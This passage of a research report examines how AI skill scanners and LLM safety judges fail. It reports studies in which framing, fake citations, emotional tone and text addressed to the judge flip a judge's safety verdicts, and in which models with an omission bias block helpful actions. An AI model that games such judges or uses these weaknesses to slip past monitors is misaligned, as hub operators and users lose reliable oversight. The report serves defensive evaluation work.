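| Qwen-Plus | 2.7% | 0.8% |
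| GPT-4o mini, content-only instructions | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.2% | 1.5% |

Most judges rarely changed their verdicts. DeepSeek and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI model built for safety classification, did so no more often than when they were given the same input again. Llama Guard 4, also built for safety classification, was much more vulnerable, so specialised training doesn't guarantee resistance.

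The additions that caused the highest flip rates changed the tone but also made a new claim, which is arguably part of the content. Additions with no new claim had a much smaller effect, flipping 2.1% of correct verdicts for GPT-4o mini and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4. With either kind of addition, the harmful material was still there in full, and a judge that looks for such material should still have found it.

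Two annotators checked a sample that included 100 flips and confirmed 90 as errors by the judge. The other ten were replies that the collection had wrongly labelled as refusals. On the 40 items that both annotators labelled, their agreement on harm was κ = 0.949. One annotator was an author of the paper and the other worked in the same laboratory. Fifty-one of the 100 flips came from a keyword detector that the study used as a baseline. One addition made that detector flag all 287 refusals it had previously classified correctly.

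Running a judge several times didn't solve the problem. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts, GPT-4o mini's highest flip rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. Llama Guard 4 gave the same wrong answer all three times for 11.9% of harmful replies. Changing the instructions worked much better. The general instructions already told GPT-4o mini to judge content, not tone. A shorter version told it to ignore framing and look only for specific, usable harmful content. For the addition that had caused the most flips, this cut the rate from 19.9% to 1.7%.

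The flip rate also varied by topic. Under the most effective addition, none of the 17 malware and hacking replies flipped for GPT-4o mini, compared with 46% of the disinformation replies. Zhou and colleagues suggest that framing blends in with prose but not with code. If so, a judge would be more reliable on a skill's scripts than on its written instructions. Seventeen replies are too few to establish this, because the true flip rate for malware and hacking could be as high as about 20% at the 95% confidence level.

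### Fake citations, emotional tone and text for the judge

Newer and stronger judges have presentation biases too. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared four judges that generate text (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 with and without extended reasoning, and Claude Opus 5.5) with 14 small decision models. A decision model answers a fixed question with a probability in a single step, without generating text, so it is fast and cheap to run. The tests measured which of two answers was better, not which was safe, so the exact rates may not carry over to security.

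In one test, adding a fake citation to the worse answer changed about 30% of the generative judges' verdicts, including those of Opus with extended reasoning. In another, rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone left only 9% to 42% of the generative judges' verdicts unchanged. The decision models tested for these biases resisted fake citations at least as well as the generative judges, but emotional rewriting strongly affected them too.

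Tone can legitimately matter when two answers are equally correct, since an angry answer may be less helpful, but the judges' instructions ranked correctness and compliance with the request above helpfulness. To check that the rewrites kept their content, GPT-5.6 and Opus compared each one with its original. They accepted at least 83% of the rewrites in every category except citations presented as quotations, where they accepted 6%. The results hardly changed when Subramanian kept only the accepted rewrites. Both checkers were among the judges under test, so a human check would have been stronger.

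When flawed reasoning was inserted into the better answer, the same judges usually changed their verdicts correctly, Haiku 97% of the time and Opus 93%. Judges can therefore respond to content and still give too much weight to presentation.

Scanned text can include wording meant to influence the judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) documents this risk in a review of 45 studies. Subramanian measured it with 300 pairs of answers, adding a message to the judge in the wrong answer of each pair. The most effective version of the message changed between 0% and 49% of correct verdicts to wrong ones, depending on the decision model. The share was below 5% for five of the 14 decision models and for all four generative judges.

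For Claude Haiku 5.5, the added text raised accuracy from 74.6% to 88.1%. Subramanian attributes this to the judge treating the attempt to influence it as evidence against the answer. Since the text always accompanied the wrong answer, that suspicion always favored the right verdict. On a hub, the same suspicion might be misplaced, because a legitimate security tool may contain examples of such text. A judge that treats them as a sign of malicious code would raise the same kind of false alarm as a regular expression.

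### When averaging judges helps

A natural response to unreliable judges is to ask several and take a majority vote. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6%.

If three language-model judges are each right 80% of the time but make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right only 80% of the time. When the judges err independently, voting makes their usual answer more likely to win, even if it is wrong. On difficult cases, where each judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority of three such judges is right 21.6% of the time.

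The same holds for averages of numerical scores. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, the average of *n* judges has an error variance of

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*.

Averaging the scores of four judges reduces the error variance to a quarter of a single judge's if their errors are independent (ρ = 0). If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 62.5%, and no number of judges can bring it below 50%. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the judges share, such as a tendency to treat financial advice as safe.

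*A Coin Flip for Safety* measured how much judges' errors overlap. For each judge, it took the responses that all the other judges had misclassified and measured that judge's accuracy on them. If the errors had been independent, the judges with overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59% would have kept those accuracies on these responses, but they scored 23%, 17% and 30%. On several types of request, the judges were almost unanimous and still mostly wrong. Their average scores also had no clear relationship with human ratings.

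The errors caused by policy wording look more independent. In every pair of judges that Weng and colleagues compared, less than 20% of the cases that flipped for either judge flipped for both, and in two pairs less than 5% did. Some of this low overlap is expected when flips are rare, since two independent judges that each flip 8% of their verdicts would overlap on only about 4% of the flipped cases. Even so, most flips affected only one judge in a pair, so a panel could outvote them.

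A panel of judges is therefore likely to help when a verdict depends on wording or presentation that happens to affect one model more than others. It helps much less when the material is difficult, because the judges tend to make the same mistake. It also can't settle a difference in standards, like the one over regulated advice, because a vote would only adopt the majority's policy. A judge is no longer independent if it reads the others' results, as GPT-5.5 did when it labelled ClawHub's skills.

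### Cross-model auditing and bias-bounded evaluation

Cross-model auditing uses a model from one developer to check the verdicts of a model from another, in the hope that they have different weaknesses. In the presentation test, some of their weaknesses did differ. The addition that flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts changed only one correct verdict by Claude Haiku 4.5. If a hub had blocked anything that either model called unsafe, that addition could have let through at most one harmful reply that both models had originally caught. However, the hub would also have blocked every safe reply that either model wrongly called unsafe.

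The same approach would have done badly on the adversarial responses. When the other judges were all wrong, the remaining judge was also wrong in 70% to 83% of cases. As an auditor, it would have confirmed most of their shared mistakes and made them look more trustworthy.

When two models disagree, somebody still has to find out which is right. In the study by Weng and colleagues, pairs of judges agreed on 63% to 88% of identical cases. At those rates, a model auditing another's verdicts would dispute at least 12% of them. All these figures come from judges that worked separately, so they don't show how reading the first model's reasoning would affect the auditor, which might notice a faulty step or accept the argument.

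Bias-bounded evaluation doesn't try to remove a judge's bias. It limits how far a measured bias can change the reported result. A simple bound follows from the flip rates. Suppose a judge calls a share *R* of responses unsafe. If presentation can turn at most a share *a* of its unsafe verdicts into safe ones, and a share *b* of its safe verdicts into unsafe ones, then under another presentation the result must lie between

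*R*(1 − *a*) and *R* + *b*(1 − *R*).

For GPT-4o mini with the general instructions, the highest flip rates were 19.9% for harmful replies and 1.9% for refusals. If this judge labels 60% of a model's responses unsafe, and those rates apply to all its verdicts, presenting the responses differently could have produced any result from 48% to 61%, so a comparison with another model at 52% would be inconclusive. With the content-only instructions, the highest flip rates were 1.7% and 2.3%, which narrows the range to 59–61%.

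The arithmetic is sound, but the bound covers only the additions tested. Zhou and colleagues tested nine, all written by hand, and a tenth could have a larger effect. The bound also measures stability rather than accuracy, so a judge that calls every response safe has a flip rate of zero and a range of zero width, however many responses it gets wrong. Correcting for accuracy, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does using precision, requires human labels on the same kind of material, because a judge's error rate changes with the model and the attack.

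A bound on an average is more useful for comparing models or scanners across many cases than for helping a hub accept or reject one skill, because a range of 48% to 61% doesn't show which verdicts would have flipped.

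## What ethics-aware scanning would require

Some disagreements between judges, such as the one over financial advice, are about which standard to use. Someone has to choose that standard before a scanner can apply it.

### Security, policy and ethics

An action breaches security if it uses access that the owner of the system or data hasn't granted. It breaks a stated policy if it violates a written rule, such as a law or a rule in a company handbook. It is ethically wrong if it mistreats someone, even if permissions and written rules allow it.

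Suppose a company gives its managers an agent that summarises when their staff are available. The agent has permission to read everyone's calendar, and the handbook lets managers use calendar data for planning. One summary mentions that Maya, an employee, sees a psychiatrist every Thursday. The agent complied with both its permissions and the handbook, but Maya has good reason to object.

| Action | Security breach? | Breaks a stated policy? | Ethically wrong? |
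|---|---|---|---|
| The agent tells a manager about Maya's psychiatric appointments | No | No | Probably |
| An agent exceeds a spending limit to get a stranded colleague home | No | Yes | Probably not |
| A nurse's agent uses another nurse's login to look up an unconscious patient's allergies | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| A skill copies customers' passwords to a stranger's server | Yes | Yes | Yes |

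A security scanner has nothing to find in the calendar case, because there is no attacker and no stolen access. *Capable but Careless* (2026) presents a benchmark for this kind of leak. Its cooperative agents work in ordinary applications and must share some information while withholding the rest. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) simulated conversations between a language model that held private information and another that tried to obtain it. The models holding the information disclosed it to recipients who weren't entitled to it as well as to those who were.

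Publishing a policy doesn't make the practices it describes acceptable. Websites in the United States usually rely on notice and consent, meaning they publish a privacy policy and treat users as having agreed to it. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2011) argues that this approach has serious weaknesses and proposes judging whether information flows suit their context. In Maya's case, a scanner that compared the agent's behaviour with the handbook would find that they matched perfectly.

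### Five things the engine needs

"Ethics-aware rule engine" is a working label for a system that applies explicit ethical norms to the facts of a case. It isn't an established standard or product category. In the calendar case, such an engine would need the following:

| Component | Example | Result if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the people affected | Maya hasn't agreed to tell her manager | The engine considers only the manager's permissions |
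| Obligations and permissions | The agent must report availability and must not reveal health information | The engine has no standard to apply to the facts |
| Exceptions | The agent may mention the appointment if Maya asks it to | The engine blocks Maya's own request for medical leave |
| Priorities | Saving a life comes before medical confidentiality | Two norms give opposite orders in an emergency |
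| An authority | Management and staff representatives adopted the norms | Nobody can justify a norm or change it |

Norms need priorities because they can conflict. If Maya collapses at work and a paramedic asks about her medical care, the confidentiality norm forbids answering, but the duty to help requires it. An engine that applies logical rules to facts can work out what to do once someone has ranked the duty to help higher, but it can't derive that ranking from the facts.

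Who adopts a norm matters because the parties have different interests. A manager might want a broad exception for planning, while Maya might want none. If the company that sells the agent writes the norms, it may choose those that cause it the least trouble. The engine should record who adopted each norm and where it applies, so people know whom to challenge.

A narrow ethics-aware scanner already exists. *Ethics Testing* (Tan, Wang and Li, 2026) describes Etor, an earlier program that uses logical rules to find unethical behaviour in open-source projects. It looks for copied code that doesn't credit its author, public projects without a licence, and unannounced licence changes. Logical rules suit these cases because developers broadly accept the norms involved and violations leave traces in the project's files and history.

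### The open texture of "harm"

Most ethical norms contain words that are harder to apply than "licence". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961) with a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general terms their open texture.

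Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers can't remove uncertainty from rules. They can't foresee every case, so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they miss. Lawmakers who ban vehicles from a park want quiet, but until someone brings in a toy car, they have no reason to decide how much quiet to give up for a child's enjoyment.

"Harm" also has clear and borderline cases. A skill that empties a user's bank account clearly causes harm. It is less clear whether a shopping skill causes harm by favouring products that pay its author a commission, if the products are good and the prices fair.

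Tan and colleagues give a real example from NetHack, a computer game with an item called the "Scroll of Genocide". A developer objected that a game should never present genocide as a tool or a toy. Others could reply that the scroll affects only imaginary monsters. Both sides know what the item does, so more facts about the code wouldn't settle the argument. A new rule that counts offensive names as harmful would settle this case, but someone would have to decide which names are offensive.

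In Hart's account, officials have to use discretion when a case falls outside the settled meaning of a norm, and their decisions guide later ones. A rule engine could do something similar by returning "undecided" in such cases and recording what the responsible authority decides. If the engine can only return "harmful" or "harmless", its definitions settle these cases without showing that someone made a choice.

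### Contextual integrity

Privacy is one area where researchers have turned ethical norms into formal rules. Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its context. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) lists the five parameters that describe a flow, applied here to Maya's appointment:

| Parameter | Value in the calendar case |
|---|---|
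| Data subject (whom the information is about) | Maya |
| Sender | The scheduling agent |
| Recipient | Maya's manager |
| Information type | A psychiatric appointment |
| Transmission principle (the condition for sharing) | Managers may use calendars for planning |

Changing one parameter can change the verdict. If the information type becomes "unavailable on Thursday afternoon", the manager learns enough to plan and nothing about Maya's health. If the transmission principle becomes "Maya asked the agent to explain her absence", the original message may be fine. A filter that always removed the word "psychiatric" would get the second case wrong. *Say Something Else* (2026) argues on similar grounds that fixed filters aren't enough and that an agent has to work out how much information is sufficient for its purpose.

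In *Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2006), Barth, Datta and colleagues expressed such norms in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens before and after an event. They count a flow as acceptable if at least one positive norm permits it and no negative norm forbids it.

For example, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US law on financial privacy, requires a financial institution to notify customers if it shares their non-public information with an unaffiliated company. As *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity* explains, the notice may come before or after the sharing. In simplified form, the norm is

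share(bank, company, customer's data) → notified earlier ∨ notified later,

where the arrow means "requires" and ∨ means "or". According to Barth and colleagues, standard methods for temporal logic can then check whether a series of actions complies, what an action obliges someone to do later, and how an organisation's policy relates to the law.

The word "later" means that no finite log can prove a violation of this simplified norm, because a bank that hasn't notified the customer after a year could still do so tomorrow. The same is true of Pérez-Acle's requirement that a program eventually answer every request. With a 30-day deadline, the log could show on day 31 whether the bank had complied.

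The norms have to come from outside the logic. Barth and colleagues took theirs from legislation, while later researchers have used surveys that describe a flow, vary one or more parameters and ask people whether it is acceptable. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) finds that practical systems tend to fix their norms in advance, drawing on legal codes, crowdsourced answers or the developers' own judgement. But the law permits many things that people find objectionable, and a survey measures what most respondents accept, which may include a flow that harms a minority.

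Norms also change. SoS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* describes a class discussion board that enforces the privacy norms of education, and raises the question of how it should adapt when online courses change those norms. Agents add another difficulty because one instruction can lead to actions in several services, each with its own norms. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the relevant contexts may be hard to identify in advance, and that researchers disagree about whether to revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity.

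### A hiring program that scores postcodes

An engine can have the right norm and still lack the facts to apply it. Take a company that forbids ethnic discrimination in hiring and uses this program to score applicants:

```
def score(applicant):
    points = applicant.years_of_experience
    if applicant.postcode in PREFERRED_POSTCODES:
        points += 3
    return points
```

The company shortlists everyone with at least 8 points. Ethnicity never appears in the program, but it often correlates with where people live, so a postcode can act as a proxy for this protected attribute.

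The static check in *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) would pass this program. The check looks for a sensitive attribute, such as gender or race, in a condition that changes an applicant's score, then compares the scores for each group and reports bias if they differ. It would catch a line that added three points for one ethnicity, but this program has no condition on ethnicity.

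Running the program won't reveal the proxy if the test changes only ethnicity, because two applicants with the same experience and postcode get the same score whatever their ethnicity. The program also meets the study's formal definition of unbiased code, which requires equal treatment when all the non-sensitive attributes stay the same. Postcode still works as a proxy because it is correlated with ethnicity in real life.

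Suppose two ethnic groups, A and B, each have 500 applicants with the same spread of experience. In each group, 30% have at least eight years and 60% have at least five. In group A, 70% live in preferred postcodes, compared with 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted from preferred postcodes | 210 of 350 | 60 of 100 |
| Shortlisted from other postcodes | 45 of 150 | 120 of 400 |
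| Total | 255 of 500 (51%) | 180 of 500 (36%) |

Four kinds of evidence would help to reveal and assess the proxy:

1. Population data would show that the preferred postcodes have a different ethnic mix from the others. That would be a reason to investigate, but the applicants might not resemble the general population.
2. Outcomes by ethnicity would show the gap between 51% and 36%.
3. A second run without the postcode points would shortlist 30% of each group, which shows that the postcode rule causes the whole gap.
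4. The reason for the rule would help to decide whether the gap is justified. An emergency repair service may need staff who live nearby, whereas an employer with remote staff would struggle to defend the rule.

None of this evidence is in the code. The outcome data may also be hard to get, because the company has to know each applicant's ethnicity. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, point out that almost all methods for measuring bias need such sensitive data, which people are often reluctant to share. Past discrimination can make the groups most at risk especially distrustful.

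A gap in outcomes doesn't prove discrimination either. Buyl and De Bie cite admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, when 44% of male and 35% of female applicants got in. The gap mostly disappeared when analysts compared men and women within each department, because women had applied more often to departments with low acceptance rates. An auditor of the hiring program would likewise have to compare applicants for the same kind of job.

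Even with complete data, someone has to choose a definition of fairness. Suppose 60 of 100 applicants in one group are qualified, and 40 of 100 in another. An employer that accepts exactly the qualified applicants makes no mistakes about either group but accepts the two groups at different rates. To accept 50 from each, it would have to reject at least 10 qualified applicants from the first group and accept at least 10 unqualified ones from the second. Equal acceptance rates and equal error rates are both reasonable goals, but Buyl and De Bie explain that they generally conflict when one group has a larger share of qualified applicants.

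### Bias rates and labels made by a model

Sun and colleagues ran their static check on programs that nine language models wrote for hiring, university admissions and medical treatment. On average, 64% of the programs showed bias when the models wrote code directly, and 40% when they reasoned first. The researchers describe these rates as conservative estimates of explicit bias, because detecting proxies would require assumptions about how other attributes relate to the sensitive ones.

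The check can also show an improvement when a model has only changed how it discriminates. If a model stopped scoring ethnicity and started scoring postcodes, its bias rate would fall. When CodeLlama reasoned first, its bias rate fell from 78% to 21%, but its code quality score also fell from 0.47 to 0.14, so part of the drop in bias may have come from programs too poor to contain a working rule of any kind.

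Sun and colleagues also examined whether biased reasoning leads to biased code. They had far too many reasoning texts to label by hand, so GPT-5.1 labeled each one as biased or unbiased. People checked the labels on 216 cases, 54 from each combination of biased or unbiased reasoning and biased or unbiased code. GPT-5.1 had an accuracy of 81.94% and an F1 of 84.71%.

By design, GPT-5.1 had labelled 108 of the texts biased and 108 unbiased. If the F1 score measures how well it detected biased reasoning, those figures imply that people agreed with all 108 "biased" labels but found bias in 39 of the 108 texts it had called unbiased, so its only errors were missed cases of bias.

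This affects the finding that unbiased reasoning can still lead to biased code. GPT-5.1 labelled 54 cases in the sample this way. Even if all 39 missed texts were among them, 15 would remain, so the effect seems real, but the labels probably make it look more common than it is.

Sun and colleagues then used the same labels to train and test a detector of biased reasoning, which had an F1 of 87.76%. That score measures how well the detector reproduces GPT-5.1's labels, including its mistakes. A keyword search scored 68.86%. The published figures imply that about 58% of the texts were labelled "biased", so flagging every text would have scored about 73%, higher than the keyword search. A text that warns against favouring men uses much the same words as one that favours them, which makes the two hard to separate by keyword.

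The detector is part of a system that rewrites biased reasoning before the model produces its code. On the tasks used to develop it, the system cut the bias rate from 56% to 9%. On 32 tasks from another collection, with new sensitive attributes such as religion and marital status, the rate fell only from 60.0% to 54.4%.

### What keyword tests can check

The method Tan and colleagues call ethics testing starts with a harmless request to a system that generates text, code, images or video. A transformation then inserts a word or phrase that represents unethical content, for instance by asking the system to rename part of a program. The system fails the test if it doesn't give a warning.

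The words come from a classification of harmful content with 13 subcategories, such as threats and scams. Choosing *k* words for each subcategory gives 13*k* words, and each can go in different places, such as function names, comments and printed text. Testers can therefore measure how many combinations of word and place they have covered, which is harder when experts improvise attacks by hand.

This design is good at finding inconsistencies. ChatGPT 3.5 put a violent phrase in a function name without showing a warning, but showed one when it put the same phrase in printed text. Image and video tools also reacted differently to closely related requests. Such differences show that a system hasn't applied a consistent standard, whichever reaction is right.

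The test is less good at establishing that something is unethical. It relies on the inserted word keeping its harmful meaning, but programmers use `kill` for the command that stops a running program. A warning about that command would be a false alarm, like a scanner's warning about a security tool. The test can also miss harm when the tester's list lacks a synonym, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. It would find nothing in the hiring program, where no word is offensive and the harm comes from three extra points.

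Tan and colleagues list judging the outputs reliably as an open challenge. Their five case studies are individual demonstrations on older systems, so they show that inconsistencies occur but not how often.

### The Fairness Monitor Agent

Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, present a system that has several of the parts an ethics-aware rule engine needs. Their Fairness Monitor Agent works alongside a language model that writes code:

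1. An analyst reads the task and lists the attributes the decision requires. Every other attribute counts as restricted.
2. The code-writing model receives the task with this list and writes a program.
3. A reviewer looks for restricted attributes that the program uses and required ones that it leaves out.
4. A repairer rewrites the program, and the review starts again, for up to three rounds.

Language models perform all these roles, so the explicit lists rest on learned judgement. Rabbi and colleagues tested the system on 343 tasks that involve decisions about people, such as who is eligible for a licence or a social benefit. A separate test ran each program on pairs of people who differed in only one sensitive attribute and reported bias if the results differed.

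| Stage | Programs with any bias | Bias by employment status | Correct use of attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 48.40% | 22.16% | 75.80% |
| After round 1 | 27.99% | 18.08% | 79.30% |
| After round 2 | 21.87% | 16.91% | 81.63% |
| After round 3 | 16.91% | 16.62% | 83.97% |

Bias by gender, race, religion, education and marital status fell below 1%. At the end, 58 programs were biased, and 57 of them used employment status. Rabbi and colleagues suggest that the reviewer accepts this attribute as reasonable because employment is closely related to income. The reviewer would then share that assumption with the model that wrote the code.

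The assumption may sometimes be right. The benchmark lists employee status among the relevant attributes for tasks about social benefits. A benefit for unemployed people has to depend on employment, but membership in a hobby club probably shouldn't. Deciding which attributes a task requires is therefore partly an ethical choice, and the system leaves it to a language model.

The 65% reduction in biased code that Rabbi and colleagues report is measured from a high baseline of 48.40%. In another part of the study, a single developer agent using the same model produced biased code in 35.95% of cases, and measured from that baseline the reduction would be 53%. The increase in correct use of attributes isn't independent evidence of better code, because the score also rises when code leaves out sensitive attributes. The experiment used GPT-3.5, an old model, and ran each task only once.

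Like Sun and colleagues, Rabbi and colleagues did not test for proxies. But the rule that restricts every unlisted attribute could stop the postcode scoring in the hiring program, because a job description that doesn't mention location gives no reason to use postcodes. The rule would work even if the system had no information about the correlation between postcodes and ethnicity. It would no longer stop the scoring if the employer's description asked for local applicants.

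Telling models to be fair increased bias in two tests. GPT-3.5's bias rate rose from 60.58% to 72.65% when the instructions told it to think step by step and ensure fairness. In a simulated team of agents, giving every agent a fairness instruction raised the rate from 24.49% to 31.06%. Sun and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning usually reduced bias, but their instructions didn't mention fairness, and they used different models and tests. It's unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

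### Moral judgement from language models

If a language model decides which attributes are fair or which disclosures are appropriate, the quality of its moral judgement matters. In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, an early attempt to train a model to make moral judgements without a list of rules. Delphi was trained on about 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations to predict what people consider acceptable, which may differ from what is right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Delphi coped better with small changes in context than models from an earlier study, and that many people found its answers intuitive.

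Current general-purpose models can sound convincing on moral questions without being consistent. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated a model's moral advice as comparable to or better than a professional ethicist's. It also cites evidence that models endorse a principle in the abstract but judge concrete cases differently, or change their justification to suit the user's apparent identity. Evaluators can find these problems only by comparing several answers, so a high rating for one answer doesn't rule them out.

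Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to models including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. When a harmful act would have produced a better overall result, the models showed a stronger omission bias than the people, meaning that the models usually preferred to do nothing.

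A second study with 490 people confirmed the omission bias. It also found that most of the models were biased towards answering "no", even when the question was reworded so that "no" recommended the opposite action. People and GPT-4o didn't show this bias.

Both biases could affect a scanner. Suppose a judge answers "no" to 60% of doubtful cases whatever the question. It blocks 60% of them if a hub asks "Should we publish this skill?" but only 40% if the hub asks "Should we reject this skill?" Weng and colleagues found that rewording a policy can change a judge's verdict, but here the policy stays the same and only the direction of the question changes. A hub can test for this by asking both questions about the same skill and checking whether the answers contradict each other.

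Omission bias is harder to detect, because blocking an action usually counts as doing nothing. A judge might block an agent from calling a neighbour about an elderly user who hasn't moved all day, because the call would reveal private information. If the user has fallen, the block does more harm than the call would have. Cheung and colleagues tested older models on moral dilemmas, so their results justify testing current judges but don't show how those judges behave.

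Models can also treat people unequally when they answer moral questions. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which they gave nine models dilemmas about people with different protected attributes, and found significant biases in all nine. The preferences varied with the model and the dilemma, so replacing one judge with another could change who benefits.

### Evidence across languages and cultures

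A public hub serves people in many countries, and a model may not reflect all their norms equally well. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that models match human moral preferences well in some languages and poorly in others. Large models also tend to give nearly the same answer every time on questions that divide people, so anyone who sees only the verdict can't tell that people disagree.

Directly translating an English test into other languages leaves culture-specific details unadapted, as Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain in *MET*. They built a benchmark of culturally situated moral decisions in several languages and trained three small models with a method based on moral theory. The models' scores rose by an average of 3.71 points, and the largest gain was 12.94 points, for Malay. The considerations that helped most differed between cultures, which suggests that one fixed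 list of ethical questions wouldn't suit every audience equally well.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) tested six leading models in nine languages to see whether the language of a question brings out moral judgements shaped by a society's institutions. The first of its two studies found no support for any of its five preregistered hypotheses. This counts against some explanations of why models' judgements differ between languages, but it doesn't show that models judge alike in every language.

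Many findings about moral judgement still come only from English. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used English scenarios to study how models respond to changes in context, and left open whether the results hold in other languages. A hub with users in Malaysia would therefore need to test its judge in Malay, on cases that people there have labelled.

### Rules, models and people

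The case for explicit rules is that people can read and challenge them. If the company's engine has a rule against revealing health information, Maya can find it, learn who adopted it and ask for an exception or a stricter version. The engine also gives every employee the same verdict on the same facts.

Critics reply that written norms cover only what someone anticipated. The words in a norm have borderline cases (their "open texture"), new technology changes the context, and a program can obey a rule against using ethnicity while scoring postcodes that correlate with it. These are good objections to relying on rules for every ethical question, but they are weaker against narrow norms with visible violations, such as Etor's requirement to credit the author of copied code.

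Supporters of learned judgement argue that a model can handle cases that no written norm covers. It could recognise that Maya's manager needs to know when she is free but not why, even if no norm mentions psychiatrists. The main objection is that a good answer in one case doesn't show which standard the model will apply in the next. For example, the tendency to answer "no" can make the verdict depend on how someone phrases the question, and no sensible authority would adopt a norm that worked that way. The model's developer has also influenced its values through training, without a mandate from the hub or its users.

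People can take responsibility for a decision and change the norm behind it, which neither rules nor models can do for them. They can also ask those affected. This matters for harms nobody foresaw, which companies often discover only through complaints. As a technology worker cited by Buyl and De Bie put it, "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

But people are slow, and a hub that reviewed every alarm by hand could need hundreds of hours for a single scan. People also disagree about fairness. Buyl and De Bie report that studies have found no general consensus on what makes an algorithm fair, and that people tend to consider a decision fairer when it benefits them. Human reviewers also have an omission bias, though it is weaker than that of the models Cheung and colleagues tested.

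Disagreement is a reason to choose the decision-makers carefully rather than hand the decision to a model, since its answer would also favor one side. For the calendar agent, a panel of only managers would probably accept more disclosure than one that also included their staff. The company would need to choose the panel before deciding what the agent may reveal.

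## Combining rules, judges and sandboxed runs

Rules, language models and people fail in different ways, so a hub may do better by combining them. The gain depends on how the hub combines their verdicts and how often they make the same mistakes.

### Requiring both flags or accepting either

Suppose a rule-based scanner has a recall of 0.62 and a false-positive rate of 0.048, much like SkillsMetric, while a judge has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10. The hub could block a skill only when both flag it, or whenever at least one does. If their errors are independent, requiring both flags gives

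recall = 0.62 × 0.90 = 0.56 and false-positive rate = 0.048 × 0.10 = 0.005.

Accepting either flag gives

recall = 1 − 0.38 × 0.10 = 0.96 and false-positive rate = 1 − 0.952 × 0.90 = 0.14.

Two checkers that tend to flag the same skills give different results. If they flag shares *x* and *y* of a group of skills and their flags have correlation ρ, the share that both flag is

*xy* + ρ√(*x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*)).

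The table applies these formulas to a hub with 300 malicious and 99,700 harmless skills. The last two rows assume a correlation of 0.2 within each group.

| Arrangement | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 186 | 4,786 | 3.7% |
| Judge alone | 270 | 9,970 | 2.6% |
| Both flags, independent errors | 167 | 479 | 26% |
| Either flag, independent errors | 289 | 14,277 | 2.0% |
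| Both flags, correlation 0.2 | 176 | 1,757 | 9% |
| Either flag, correlation 0.2 | 280 | 12,998 | 2.1% |

Even this mild correlation almost quadruples the false alarms when the hub requires both flags. When either flag is enough, the correlation raises the number of missed malicious skills from 11 to 20. In the extreme case, the judge would flag every harmless skill that the rules flag, so requiring both flags would remove no false alarms.

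An error correlation of 0.2 is realistic for language-model judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better and compared their errors. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

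Choosing models from different developers may not reduce shared errors much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from different developers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found correlated errors between small decision models and language models that generate text, and found that passing cases from one kind of judge to the other helped little.

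The leading models and the small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. That suggests a very different second checker is worth having, though the study didn't test rules. The second checker also has to be accurate. A vote of all 11 leading and small models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

### A judge that sees only flagged skills

Many systems save money by sending the judge only what the rules have flagged, which has the same effect as requiring both to flag a skill. In the example above, the judge would read about 5% of the skills and could clear most of the false alarms, but 114 of the 300 malicious skills would never reach it, so a better judge wouldn't catch them either. SkillSpector's language-model pass avoids this limit by reading unflagged files too.

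The alternative is to make the first stage flag far too much, as the three-stage scanner in *SkillSieve* (Hou and Yang, 2026) does. Its rules check every skill. A language model then answers four questions about each flagged skill, such as whether its permissions fit its purpose. Finally, three models from different developers vote on the skills that still look dangerous. If they disagree, they read each other's evidence and vote again.

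| Stage | Malicious skills still flagged | Harmless skills still flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 55 | 335 |
| After the rules | 55 | 106 |
| After the four questions | 55 | 28 |
| After the vote | 52 | 5 |

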